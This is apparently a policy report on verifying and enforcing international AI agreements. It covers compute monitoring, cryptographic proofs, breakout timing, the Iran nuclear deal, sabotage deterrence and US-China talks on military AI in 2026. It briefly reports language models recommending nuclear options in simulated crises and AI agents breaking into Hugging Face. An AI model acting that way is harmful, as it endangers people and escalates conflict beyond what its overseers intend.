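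**Tamper-evident logs.** Logs can cover the time between inspectors' visits. The method relies on a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. A data center could send inspectors a hash of each day's log without revealing what the log contains. If the inspectors later had doubts about a particular day, they could ask for that log and check it against the hash. A match would show that nobody had rewritten the log since the hash was sent, but not that the log was accurate when it was written.

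*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that a device, rather than the operator, record the traffic into and out of a data center. Both sides would know the device's design, and it would sit on the data center's cables. It would send hashes of the traffic to the inspectors, who would not hold the data itself. They could later require the owner to send the same data again and check whether the hashes matched. They could also rerun some of the declared work on their own machines.

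Some AI chips already have security features that could record or certify what the chips run. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually give the most precise checks, but both countries would have to trust the chips' supplier. The draft agreement on superintelligence would allow its governing council to disable chips remotely if the council could not verify compliance. A government might reasonably fear that a rival would find a way to disable its chips in a crisis. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any remote shutdown.

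### How a proof can keep the work secret

Zero-knowledge proofs could reveal even less. They let an operator convince an inspector that it performed a calculation correctly without showing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains how they work. The operator rewrites the calculation as a long list of simple equations, mostly additions and multiplications. It then sends the inspector a commitment, a short fingerprint of all the numbers that prevents the operator from changing them later. Finally, it proves that the numbers satisfy every equation.

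The last step often uses a technique called sumcheck, which a list of four numbers can illustrate. Suppose the operator has committed to 3, 5, 2 and 7, and claims that they add up to 17. The check has four stages:

1. The operator sends the totals of the two halves of the list, 8 and 9. The inspector confirms that they add up to 17.
2. The inspector picks a random number, say 4. The operator uses it to merge each number in the first half with its partner in the second. The 3 and 2 become 3 + 4 × (2 − 3) = −1, and the 5 and 7 become 5 + 4 × (7 − 5) = 13.
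3. The inspector merges the two totals in the same way, which gives 8 + 4 × (9 − 8) = 12. The new numbers, −1 and 13, must add up to this, and they do.
4. The inspector picks another random number, say 3, which merges −1 and 13 into −1 + 3 × 14 = 41. The inspector checks this single number against the original commitment.

An operator who falsely claimed a total of 18 would have to send false halves, such as 8 and 10. The inspector would then expect 8 + 4 × (10 − 8) = 16, but the merged numbers would still add up to 12. In each round, only one choice of random number would let the false claim pass, and real systems choose from so many numbers that this almost never happens. A full proof also disguises the totals, which would otherwise reveal some information.

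Each round halves the list, so a billion numbers take only about 30 rounds. The inspector does very little work, but the operator has to process every remaining number in every round, about two billion in all, on top of the original calculation. That burden matters for training runs of 10²⁶ operations. The proof covers only the calculation the operator submits, so inspectors would still need inventories and visits to learn whether other chips were doing something else.

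### What researchers have tested

Researchers have tested some of these methods, but many exist only as designs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to restrict advanced AI, describes several methods in its *Summary* (2026) of six workshop papers. Another MIRI *Summary* (2026), of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, covers the security of existing chips. The table sets out the evidence.

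| Method | What exists | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence | Long experience with other weapons | Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear |
| Recognizing training from how chips behave | A working classifier, according to MIRI | Operators may disguise their work |
| Rerunning declared work | Exact reproduction of a trained model's outputs, according to MIRI | Shows nothing about work that nobody declared |
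| Recording a data center's traffic | A schematic design | Both sides would have to vet and install the device |
| Security features in chips | Some versions in common use | Existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced state, according to MIRI |

An inspector could check AI work by rerunning it and comparing the outputs, but the same model can give slightly different outputs on different machines. If the inspector has to accept an approximate match, there is room to hide information in the differences. Naci Cankaya showed that most of this variation comes from differences in hardware and software setup, and that an inspector who knows the setup can reproduce the outputs exactly, even on different hardware. This removes an obstacle to inspection, but the demonstration used models that had already finished training, so it does not by itself show that a training run can be verified.

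Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computation an operator could hide, but that extra restrictions on the operator could reduce the uncertainty to about 6 percent of a machine's declared capacity.

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually combine six largely independent layers of verification. Three use technology (chip security features, network taps and physical sensors) and three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence). They drew on 18 expert interviews and found plausible answers to every practical problem they identified. But they say that determined states could probably get around the technical layers without much more research, and that only the layers that depend on people could be ready with little preparation.

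If each of the three human layers had a 30 percent chance of revealing a violation, and the layers were independent, there would be a 66 percent chance that at least one revealed it. That would be enough in the earlier example of a closed deal, where A needed to detect about half of B's attempts. If the layers always succeeded or failed together, the chance would stay at 30 percent. The layers are less independent in a police state, which frightens both whistleblowers and the people inspectors interview. The Soviet germ weapons program, for instance, stayed largely secret for years despite its huge workforce.

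False alarms would also be a problem. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation. If they dismissed every anomaly as a fault, they would deter nobody. Suppose monitors check 500 data centers every month, with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each time. They would get about 60 false alarms a year. With one real violation a year and a 90 percent chance of catching it, only about 1.5 percent of alarms would be genuine. The two sides would need to agree in advance how to investigate an alarm, with the operator disclosing more at each stage until the inspectors could tell a fault from cheating. They would also have to test the equipment first to learn which faults are common.

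Other proposals focus on systems that rivals could install soon. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) recommends equipment that engineers could add quickly to existing data centers. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examine several possible agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study led from Oxford. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics to make their conclusions more robust, according to the abstract published by IAPS, a policy institute that contributed to the study.

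### Why a threshold weakens

Even perfect monitoring of large training runs would become less useful over time. Hidden data centers, or training spread over many smaller sites, could escape a system built to watch a few large sites. MIRI considers this a serious problem for existing and proposed thresholds, and recommends protecting whistleblowers, tracking chips and limiting unregistered hardware.

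Better methods also let developers train an equally capable model with less computation. Lamberth and Scharre cite an image recognition test on which the computation needed to reach a given score halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If training in general improved that fast, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations today would need about 6 × 10²⁴ three years later, a sixteenth as many. Negotiators could lower the threshold to keep up, but each reduction would cover more companies, universities and data centers, and so require more monitoring.

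Daley adds that some models now gain abilities by spending more computation on each answer, with no new training run to declare. He still considers large runs worth monitoring for now, because they produce evidence before the model is finished. Baker and colleagues note more generally that inspectors may be able to prove a company used fewer than a certain number of operations, but someone still has to show that staying below that number makes the world safer. Tests of the finished model could help show this, but MIRI notes that AI's abilities are growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

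### When better monitoring reveals more

Many proposals rest on the hope that technology will let inspectors learn more about compliance without seeing as much unrelated information. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Harack works, describes an ideal scheme as one that proves a state is following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets.

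Daley thinks software that can spot a forbidden training run in a mass of records can also find secrets in the records of a permitted one. A series of reports showing only that a laboratory had stayed within the rules could reveal how often it runs experiments. Data on idle or broken chips could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine such records with satellite images, electricity use, hiring and published research to learn how quickly the country could mobilize its computing power in a crisis. It could also keep the records and analyze them again years later with better AI, so a government has to worry about what its data might reveal then.

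A government with these fears would hand over less data, which would start the cycle of doubt and demands for more access. Better analysis could reduce the doubt, but it would also make the data the government still shared more revealing. A better monitoring system could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

Daley supports this argument with the history of nuclear test talks and with reasoning about AI, not with measurements of what compliance records reveal. The loop is not inevitable, because it depends on governments expecting the worst from every disclosure. A state that valued an agreement highly might accept some leakage, as West Germany did. But the risk also depends on how closely the inspected site is tied to other government work. Inspectors there visited nuclear plants, which had little to do with the rest of the army, while a large data center might hold work for half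 the government.

He proposes "filterability", meaning that the system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they happen to learn. The inspected state should confirm this separation through its own audits. For example, a country could report each data center's chip use every day, or a trusted system could combine the records and report only whether any site had broken the rule. The second option would reveal far less, but if a site had broken the rule, inspectors would not know where to look. Tests for leaks would have to cover what someone could learn by querying such a system many times and combining the results with other sources.

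Nuclear scientists have faced a similar problem in checking warheads without revealing their designs. One method compares a warhead with a template, a warhead that experts have already confirmed as genuine. Detailed radiation measurements could reveal the design, so researchers put an "information barrier" between the detector and the inspector. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) reports a physical demonstration of a complete system that measures and restricts the information without any software or programmable part. This makes the system easier to trust, since neither side has to worry about hidden code. It would be hard to do the same for AI monitoring, because checking a data center's records takes computers, which each side would also have to trust.

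Daley accepts that filterability has limits. He cites recent work that measured and reduced the information leaked in six narrow verification tasks, but says it does not show that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state. Some leakage is unavoidable, and no filter can stop a rival's spies from learning the same things in other ways. He therefore expects his remedy only to slow the loop. He also wants joint testing to run in short, repeated cycles, beginning with unofficial exercises if necessary, because AI changes too quickly for testing to move as slowly as the work on nuclear tests did.

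## Whether a violation would be caught and answered in time

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that the risk of detection deters a state from cheating on an arms agreement only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He developed the argument at RAND in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) and made it again in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?". Forty years later, the defense analyst Brad Roberts returned to the article in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001), quoting Iklé's warning that a state will cheat "if it thinks it can discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

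A state that intends to cheat has good reason to test how its rivals respond. Hiding a weapons program takes money and skill, but a state can weaken the response with denials, delays and steps so small that nobody wants a crisis over them. Russian denials helped prolong the dispute over the INF Treaty for many years. Iklé also expected injured states to hesitate, because other policies would matter more to them than punishing a past violation. He had little faith in world opinion because he thought the public forgot too quickly.

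Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response to a violation. Restorative measures return the injured state to where it would have been without the agreement, while punitive measures also leave the violator worse off. He thought restorative measures deterred poorly, because the cheater could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". Suppose successful cheating is worth 10 to a state and its rival has a 50 percent chance of catching it. If the rival only restores the balance, the cheater gains 5 on average and never loses. To make cheating unprofitable, the rival has to impose a loss of more than 10. That loss would have to exceed 2.5 if the chance of detection were 80 percent, and 40 if it were 20 percent.

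Punishment also burdens the state that imposes it. Iklé wrote that a country must be visibly ready for a "double sacrifice", meaning higher military spending and the risk of a fiercer arms competition. A violator may doubt that voters would accept either. Roberts adds that many members of a large treaty are not threatened by any given violation and so have little reason to help punish it, a problem that grew as treaties gained members after 1961. Allies may also reject the evidence, as many did when the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Evidence of a secret AI project would probably be harder to show to the public than a photograph of a missile.

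### The timing test

Even a determined government may respond too late. Breakout means moving from compliance to a usable forbidden capability before others can respond. To prevent it, other states have to detect the violation, decide what to do and carry out their response before the violator has the capability.

Suppose a state starts a forbidden training run that will take six months, and monitors have a 30 percent chance of noticing it each month. The chance that they miss it every month is 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent, so they have an 88 percent chance of noticing it before it ends. But if governments then need four months to agree on what the monitors found and stop the run, monitors must notice it in the first two months for governments to stop it in time. The chance of that is 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent. The table shows the chance of stopping the run in time for different delays, and for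 a state that has enough chips to finish in three months.

| Time needed to decide and respond | Six-month run | Three-month run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 percent | 66 percent |
| One month | 83 percent | 51 percent |
| Two months | 76 percent | 30 percent |
| Four months | 51 percent | 0 percent |

With a four-month delay, monitors would need a 66 percent chance of noticing the run each month, instead of 30 percent, to restore the overall chance to 88 percent. Cutting the delay may be easier. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be, and to have a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

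Late discovery is especially harmful with AI, because switching off the data center doesn't recover a trained model that its owner has already copied. Daley writes that a system which finds a forbidden run only at this stage provides information but no warning. A rival can still use that information to restart its own program or strengthen its computer networks. How much time it has depends on what the model does. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite sceptics who point out that new inventions still have to go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. An army might need years to build a new model into its weapons, but it could immediately use one that finds flaws in enemy software.

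An army could break limits on autonomous weapons with an overnight software update, leaving other states almost no time to detect the violation and respond. Such an agreement is safe only for states that could survive a first attack and retaliate.

### The Iran nuclear deal

In 2015 Iran and six world powers built an agreement around the time needed to respond to a violation. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. To make uranium for a bomb, centrifuges raise the proportion of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a nuclear explosion, to about 90 percent. Nuclear analysts use "breakout" in a narrower sense, to mean the time a country needs to make enough of this material for one weapon.

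In 2013, Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, was two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). Iran had more than 10,000 working centrifuges and about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent, a level that takes about 90 percent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. The 2015 nuclear deal lengthened the breakout time to about a year by limiting Iran to 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, 3.67 percent enrichment and a 300-kilogram stockpile. Jon Wolfsthal, then on the US National Security Council, later said the year was supposed to give other countries time to respond, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

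In November 2017 the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitored the Iran nuclear deal, reported that Iran was complying, according to The Iran Primer, a reference site. In May 2018 Donald Trump withdrew the United States and restored the sanctions, complaining that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or the armed groups it supported. Iran kept to the limits until the summer of 2019, when it began to exceed them because it was no longer getting the economic benefits, according to PBS's *Key moments in the unraveling of the Iran nuclear deal*. According to The Iran Primer's *Timeline*, Iran first exceeded the stockpile limit in July 2019, then enriched uranium to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent in April 2021.

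| Date | Estimated time to make material for one bomb |
|---|---|
| 2013, before any agreement | 2 to 3 months |
| 2016 to early 2019 | About 12 months |
| June 2020 | 3 to 6 months |
| March 2023 | 10 to 15 days |
| May 2025 | Probably less than a week |

Iran was the party under suspicion, but the United States openly left the nuclear deal first. Iran was also open about its early breaches, telling inspectors in advance and saying it would reverse them if it got the promised relief. Although detection was almost perfect, Iran's breakout time fell from a year to a week. The United States had already imposed the sanctions it would have used to punish a breach, so it had much less left to threaten. Critics also complained that the deal's limits on enrichment would start to expire in January 2026 even if everyone complied.

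A short breakout time can be a reason to attack a country, as the Arms Control Association warned in 2020, even though it doesn't show that the country wants a bomb. American intelligence agencies said in 2025 that Iran was not building one, but Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that June and went to war with it again on February 28, 2026. An agreement in June 2026 was supposed to end the war, but the United States carried out new strikes in November, as Euronews' *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks* (2026) reported. In early December it was still blockading Iranian ports, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*.

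The attacks damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium, and in March 2026 the US director of national intelligence testified that Iran had not resumed enrichment. They also ended most of the monitoring. Before the first strikes Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and nobody outside the country knows exactly where all of it is. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States and three European governments called this "stonewalling". Inspectors had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day Israel attacked, and they have still not seen it.

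In November 2026 the IAEA reported regular traffic near the Isfahan tunnels where Iran probably stores enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). The agency also said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The Arms Control Association argued in March 2026 that force can't remove the risk of an Iranian bomb, because Iran would keep its expertise and probably its key materials.

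Two weaknesses of the one-year figure would also affect an AI agreement. The estimate assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, but the US government had long thought that Iran was more likely to use secret ones. A response time calculated for declared data centers would be just as unreliable if a state had hidden ones. State Department officials also said that returning to the deal's limits would no longer restore a full year, because Iran had gained experience with better centrifuges while breaching them. Similarly, a laboratory that discovered a more efficient training method during a forbidden run would still know it after the chips were back under inspection.

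### What could follow a violation of an AI agreement

*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, from the National Institute for Public Policy, examines the responses to four past violations and lists possible responses, including inaction, renegotiation, sanctions, a matching breach and military action. For AI, the mildest useful response is more inspection. Daley puts it first on a scale of graduated consequences, and it suits cases where a technical fault may have caused the alarm. But in the example above, two months of inspectors' questions would lower the chance of stopping a six-month run from 88 to 76 percent, unless the operator had to pause the run in the meantime.

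A violator loses more when it is cut off from trade. Daley suggests the parties could suspend access to each other's markets. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would enforce standards that keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Companies would have reason to join because outsiders could lose access to profitable markets.

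Sanctions have sometimes worked. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, credited them with helping to persuade its leaders to accept American demands, although North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Iklé expected sanctions to influence cautious violators more than adventurous ones. They would also be slow to affect a training run, because a country refused more chips can keep using the ones it has. The United States already restricts sales of its best chips to China, so it has less left to withhold.

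A government could instead match the violation by restarting its own training. This is one of Iklé's restorative measures, and it works well only if the government can catch up. If it discovered the run in the fourth month and needed two months to reassemble its staff and chips, it would start six months behind. The threat to restart may also be hard to believe. A government that signed because it feared losing control of superintelligence might decide that two countries racing would be worse than one training alone, and a rival aware of this could cheat without expecting a race.

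### Deterrence by sabotage

Sabotage could stop a training run already under way without the violator's cooperation. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that major powers may soon deter each other this way. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state raced to build superintelligence, its rivals could disable the project, for example with a cyberattack. Every state would know this and so should be deterred from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may arise and suggesting ways to keep it stable, not calling for attacks.

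Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) needs no signed treaty, and each state can assume the worst about the others. But according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), rivals would have to agree on clear red lines that they could monitor, and each would have to believe that the others were able and willing to act. The leading AI projects would need security strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the models, yet weak enough for rival states to see the work and disrupt it. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability to missiles under the ABM Treaty, but that treaty set written limits that satellites could check, so a stable form of MAIM might also depend on an agreement.

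*Against racing to AGI* adds that MAIM works only if the relevant decision-makers already believe in it, and there may always be a leader who doesn't know about it. Better chips and training methods would also let smaller projects reach the same result, so the arrangement would probably be temporary. It would be unstable if only missiles could stop a project, since a missile strike on another nuclear power could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who wrote the paper, still don't conclude that states should reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation and a slower one would leave more time to make AI safe.

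Karl Mueller's chapter in the Kreps and colleagues volume adds that a government can deter an attack by threatening to retaliate only if it can tell who attacked. The victim of a subtle cyberattack might blame the wrong country, or mistake the damage for an ordinary fault and start again. Mueller also discusses reassurance, such as greater transparency or shared technology, which would make leaving a rival's project alone more attractive than attacking it.

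The critics' most basic objection to sabotage is that it depends on the same intelligence as an agreement, but mistakes do much more harm. In the earlier example, monitoring 500 data centers produced about 60 false alarms a year for every real violation. Inspectors could follow up those alarms with questions, but a government that answered each one with a cyberattack would damage about 60 compliant data centers to stop one violation, and the owners would have every reason to hide their next project better.

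Leaders would also have to judge the same evidence the same way. In 2025 American intelligence agencies said that Iran was not building a bomb, and in November 2026 Trump said he was "totally convinced" that bombing Iran had been necessary. Both statements can be sincere, because the agencies were describing what Iran was doing and Trump was talking mainly about what it might do. But deterrence requires each side to know beforehand what would provoke an attack, and Iran could not have learned that from the published assessment.

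### When the prize is too large

The more a state could gain by cheating, the larger the punishment needed to deter it. A cheater with a 51 percent chance of being stopped in time is deterred only if its loss from punishment would be about 96 percent of its gain from success. If the chance is 88 percent, 13 percent is enough. Rivals could impose such penalties when success means a somewhat better weapon. When it means lasting dominance over every other country, even 13 percent may be more than they can impose, and a state that succeeded could ignore any punishment they tried afterwards.

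The country that is ahead may have little reason to accept limits. Daley thinks a lagging state might welcome monitoring if a lead could become permanent, but that the leader would refuse it. Suppose dominance is worth 100, losing the race is worth 0, and an agreement both sides keep is worth 60 to each. A country with an 80 percent chance of winning expects 80 from the race and refuses to sign, while its rival expects 20 and would sign. If their chances were 55 and 45 percent, both would sign. But Gan's model suggests that nearly level rivals also need the best monitoring.

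The leader's calculation changes if it believes the race itself is dangerous. A 30 percent chance of a disaster that ruined both countries would reduce the value of racing from 80 to 56, and the leader would then prefer the agreement. Katzke and Futerman's argument for restraint depends on the same belief.

Experts disagree about whether a lead would last. Rendall and colleagues describe the fear that AI could speed up its own development so quickly that one state gained a decisive advantage, such as the ability to find a rival's missile submarines or a missile defense that nothing could get through. The political scientist James Fearon, also in the Kreps volume, argues that AI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability, because nobody could test a disarming attack under real conditions and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off computer networks.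 Others think that spies would soon steal any advantage. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quicker to attack in a crisis.

How much a state gains by cheating, and how quickly it can do so, depend on the limit. Drone software can change overnight, but a slightly more autonomous drone is unlikely to decide the balance of power, so modest penalties might be enough to deter cheating. A training run aimed at superintelligence would take months and use a large data center, which would give rivals more time to notice it. But if its owner expected to rule the world afterwards, it would have little reason to care about the penalty.

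## Whether the United States, China and Russia want any limits now

Monitoring and penalties help governments that want a limit but don't trust each other to keep it. A government that prefers racing to a shared limit, as in the deadlock game, will refuse an agreement even if inspectors could check it perfectly. Since 2024, the United States, China and Russia have given some evidence of which limits each wants through what they have signed, refused and said.

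### American and Chinese understandings since 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American team and treated the talks as a specialized channel for managing AI's risks. China treated them more as a way to steady its overall relationship with the United States, as it had with earlier talks on climate change.

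That November, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Lonergan warns in War on the Rocks that AI could still push the people in control toward escalation, even if it only advises them. She cites research in which some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, tended to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. She also writes that in spring 2026, while American forces were fighting Iran, Washington and Beijing came close to war over a false piece of intelligence that AI had produced. Both governments have reason to fear such an accident.

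The 2024 statement doesn't bind Russia, which inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders. Outsiders know little about how much of it works automatically.

Official talks on AI then stopped for two years. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research organization in Washington, called scepticism about such talks appropriate but supported trying again. It argued that Chinese models would soon match the American ones that were finding security flaws experts had missed for decades, and that people could misuse a model from either country to cause catastrophic harm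 anywhere.

The new dialogue was first held in September, during the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. When Xi visited Washington later that month, each government published its own account of what the presidents had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which match closely. Both include a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, another round in or by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents.

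The two texts use different names for the technology. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", and The Straits Times reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to adopt this term, but the Chinese text still said "AI". The name itself hardly matters, but the mismatch was an early sign that one government might announce an agreement missing from the other's documents.

By mid-November the incident channel was still not operating, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly.

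### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, their third meeting of the year. The understanding that people must take part in military decisions comes from Bessent, who described it on the television channel CNBC the next day. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included it. The published accounts differ in how much they cover:

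| Source | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Bessent, November 20 | People should always take part in any military decision that AI makes, AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, and no major operation should start without a person involved |
| Trump, November 20 | The two leaders will set up "joint guardrails" on AI |
| Xinhua, November 19 | Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control |

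Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carries the Xinhua version, which presents human control as something Xi called for and doesn't mention weapons or armies. The Chinese foreign ministry's account doesn't mention limits on military systems either, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The two presidents may still have said what Bessent reported, since governments often leave parts of a conversation out of their summaries, but China could field a weapon that broke his rule without contradicting either account.

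Bessent's account also contains more than one rule. Suppose a general approves an offensive, and 500 drones then spend a week choosing and attacking targets without further orders. The offensive satisfies the rule about major operations because a person was involved in launching it. But it breaks the rule about any military decision that AI makes, because each drone decided alone whom to attack. Centrum.cz likewise asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. Udinmwen adds that the two governments would have to decide which operations count as major.

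Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its enemies do. He expects commanders on both sides to rely on AI recommendations under the pressure of war unless the two countries define which decisions people must make.

American plans point in a similar direction. On September 30, less than a week after Xi's visit to Washington, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). The command is compatible with Bessent's narrower rule but hard to reconcile with his broader one. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgment and accountability in American military AI, but Congress has not passed them. Beijing would learn more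 about American intentions from a law that bound the Pentagon than from a television interview.

Trump's "joint guardrails" are vaguer still. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them, or how they would apply. But they were a change for a president who had insisted that regulating AI would help China win. KJZZ also reports that Trump and Xi then held their first three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin, which produced only an agreement to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

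The second round of the AI dialogue was due on November 27, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, 2026). Bessent had said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". It is unclear whether the round took place. On November 30, Centrum.cz reported that neither government had yet published rules for military AI or a way to check them.

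### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Russia belongs to the CCW, so it can block any decision there on autonomous weapons. The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from November 16 to 21, 2026, after more than ten years of discussion. A News reports that it gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered negotiations on a binding one.

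About 100 states want binding rules. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The resolution had more support partly because an instrument could be a set of voluntary guidelines, which would commit governments to less than a treaty.

The United States and Russia have both argued that the existing laws of war are enough. Russia voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. The United States supported that resolution but voted against a later one in 2025, under Trump. American policy requires commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that lets the Pentagon decide what is appropriate for each weapon.

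China has said that it supports a ban, but it defines the banned weapons narrowly. Its 2018 paper for the CCW listed five features: they kill, operate without human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, strike indiscriminately, and learn to behave in ways that people did not expect. If a weapon needs all five features to fall under the ban, an army could avoid the ban by fitting an off switch, which commanders would want anyway because a weapon that nobody can stop endangers its own side. China could therefore support this ban without giving up anything it is likely to want.

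The two-year mandate could be adopted only if the United States, China and Russia did not object. They may have accepted it because it keeps the subject in a forum where each has a veto. The alternative was for frustrated states to write a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. In 2028 each of the three will still be able to block a binding text.

### The REAIM summits

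Governments commit to even less at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), because the declarations have no legal force and nobody checks compliance. The United States and China both endorsed the first declaration, in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Neither country endorsed the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its 20 principles, which included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and testing and risk assessment. Russia has endorsed none of the three.

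The A Coruña result is some evidence against the idea that rivals will accept any limit that is easy to meet, since a government could sign those principles without changing a single weapon. The choice of forum seems to have mattered, because a text drafted mainly by European and Asian middle powers suits neither the United States nor China, however mild it is. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA, yet he was willing to discuss guardrails with Xi. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry said in September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI.

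### American complaints about China

Bessent's distrust is mostly about hacking. He told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, which he called "dangerous", and that the best defense was for American laboratories to stay ahead. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he saw no conflict between this competition and the agreement on military decisions. His claim about attacks is too sweeping, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face earlier in the year ran on models from OpenAI, an American company. But criminals and spies do use Chinese models, many of which anyone can download and run without supervision.

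American officials also point to promises that they say China has broken. In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, and by 2018 American officials were saying publicly that China was breaking the pledge. In February 2026, a senior State Department official accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test in 2020, although China had signed the treaty banning such tests. China rejected the accusation, and the treaty's international network of sensors has not confirmed it.

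The 2015 pledge had no inspectors and covered an activity that is hard to trace, so the model of a closed deal would predict cheating. An AI incident channel would have the same weakness. The alleged nuclear test shows a different problem. Even with sensors around the world, the evidence of a small explosion can be open to dispute, and each government then interprets it according to what it already believes.

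### Chinese complaints about the United States

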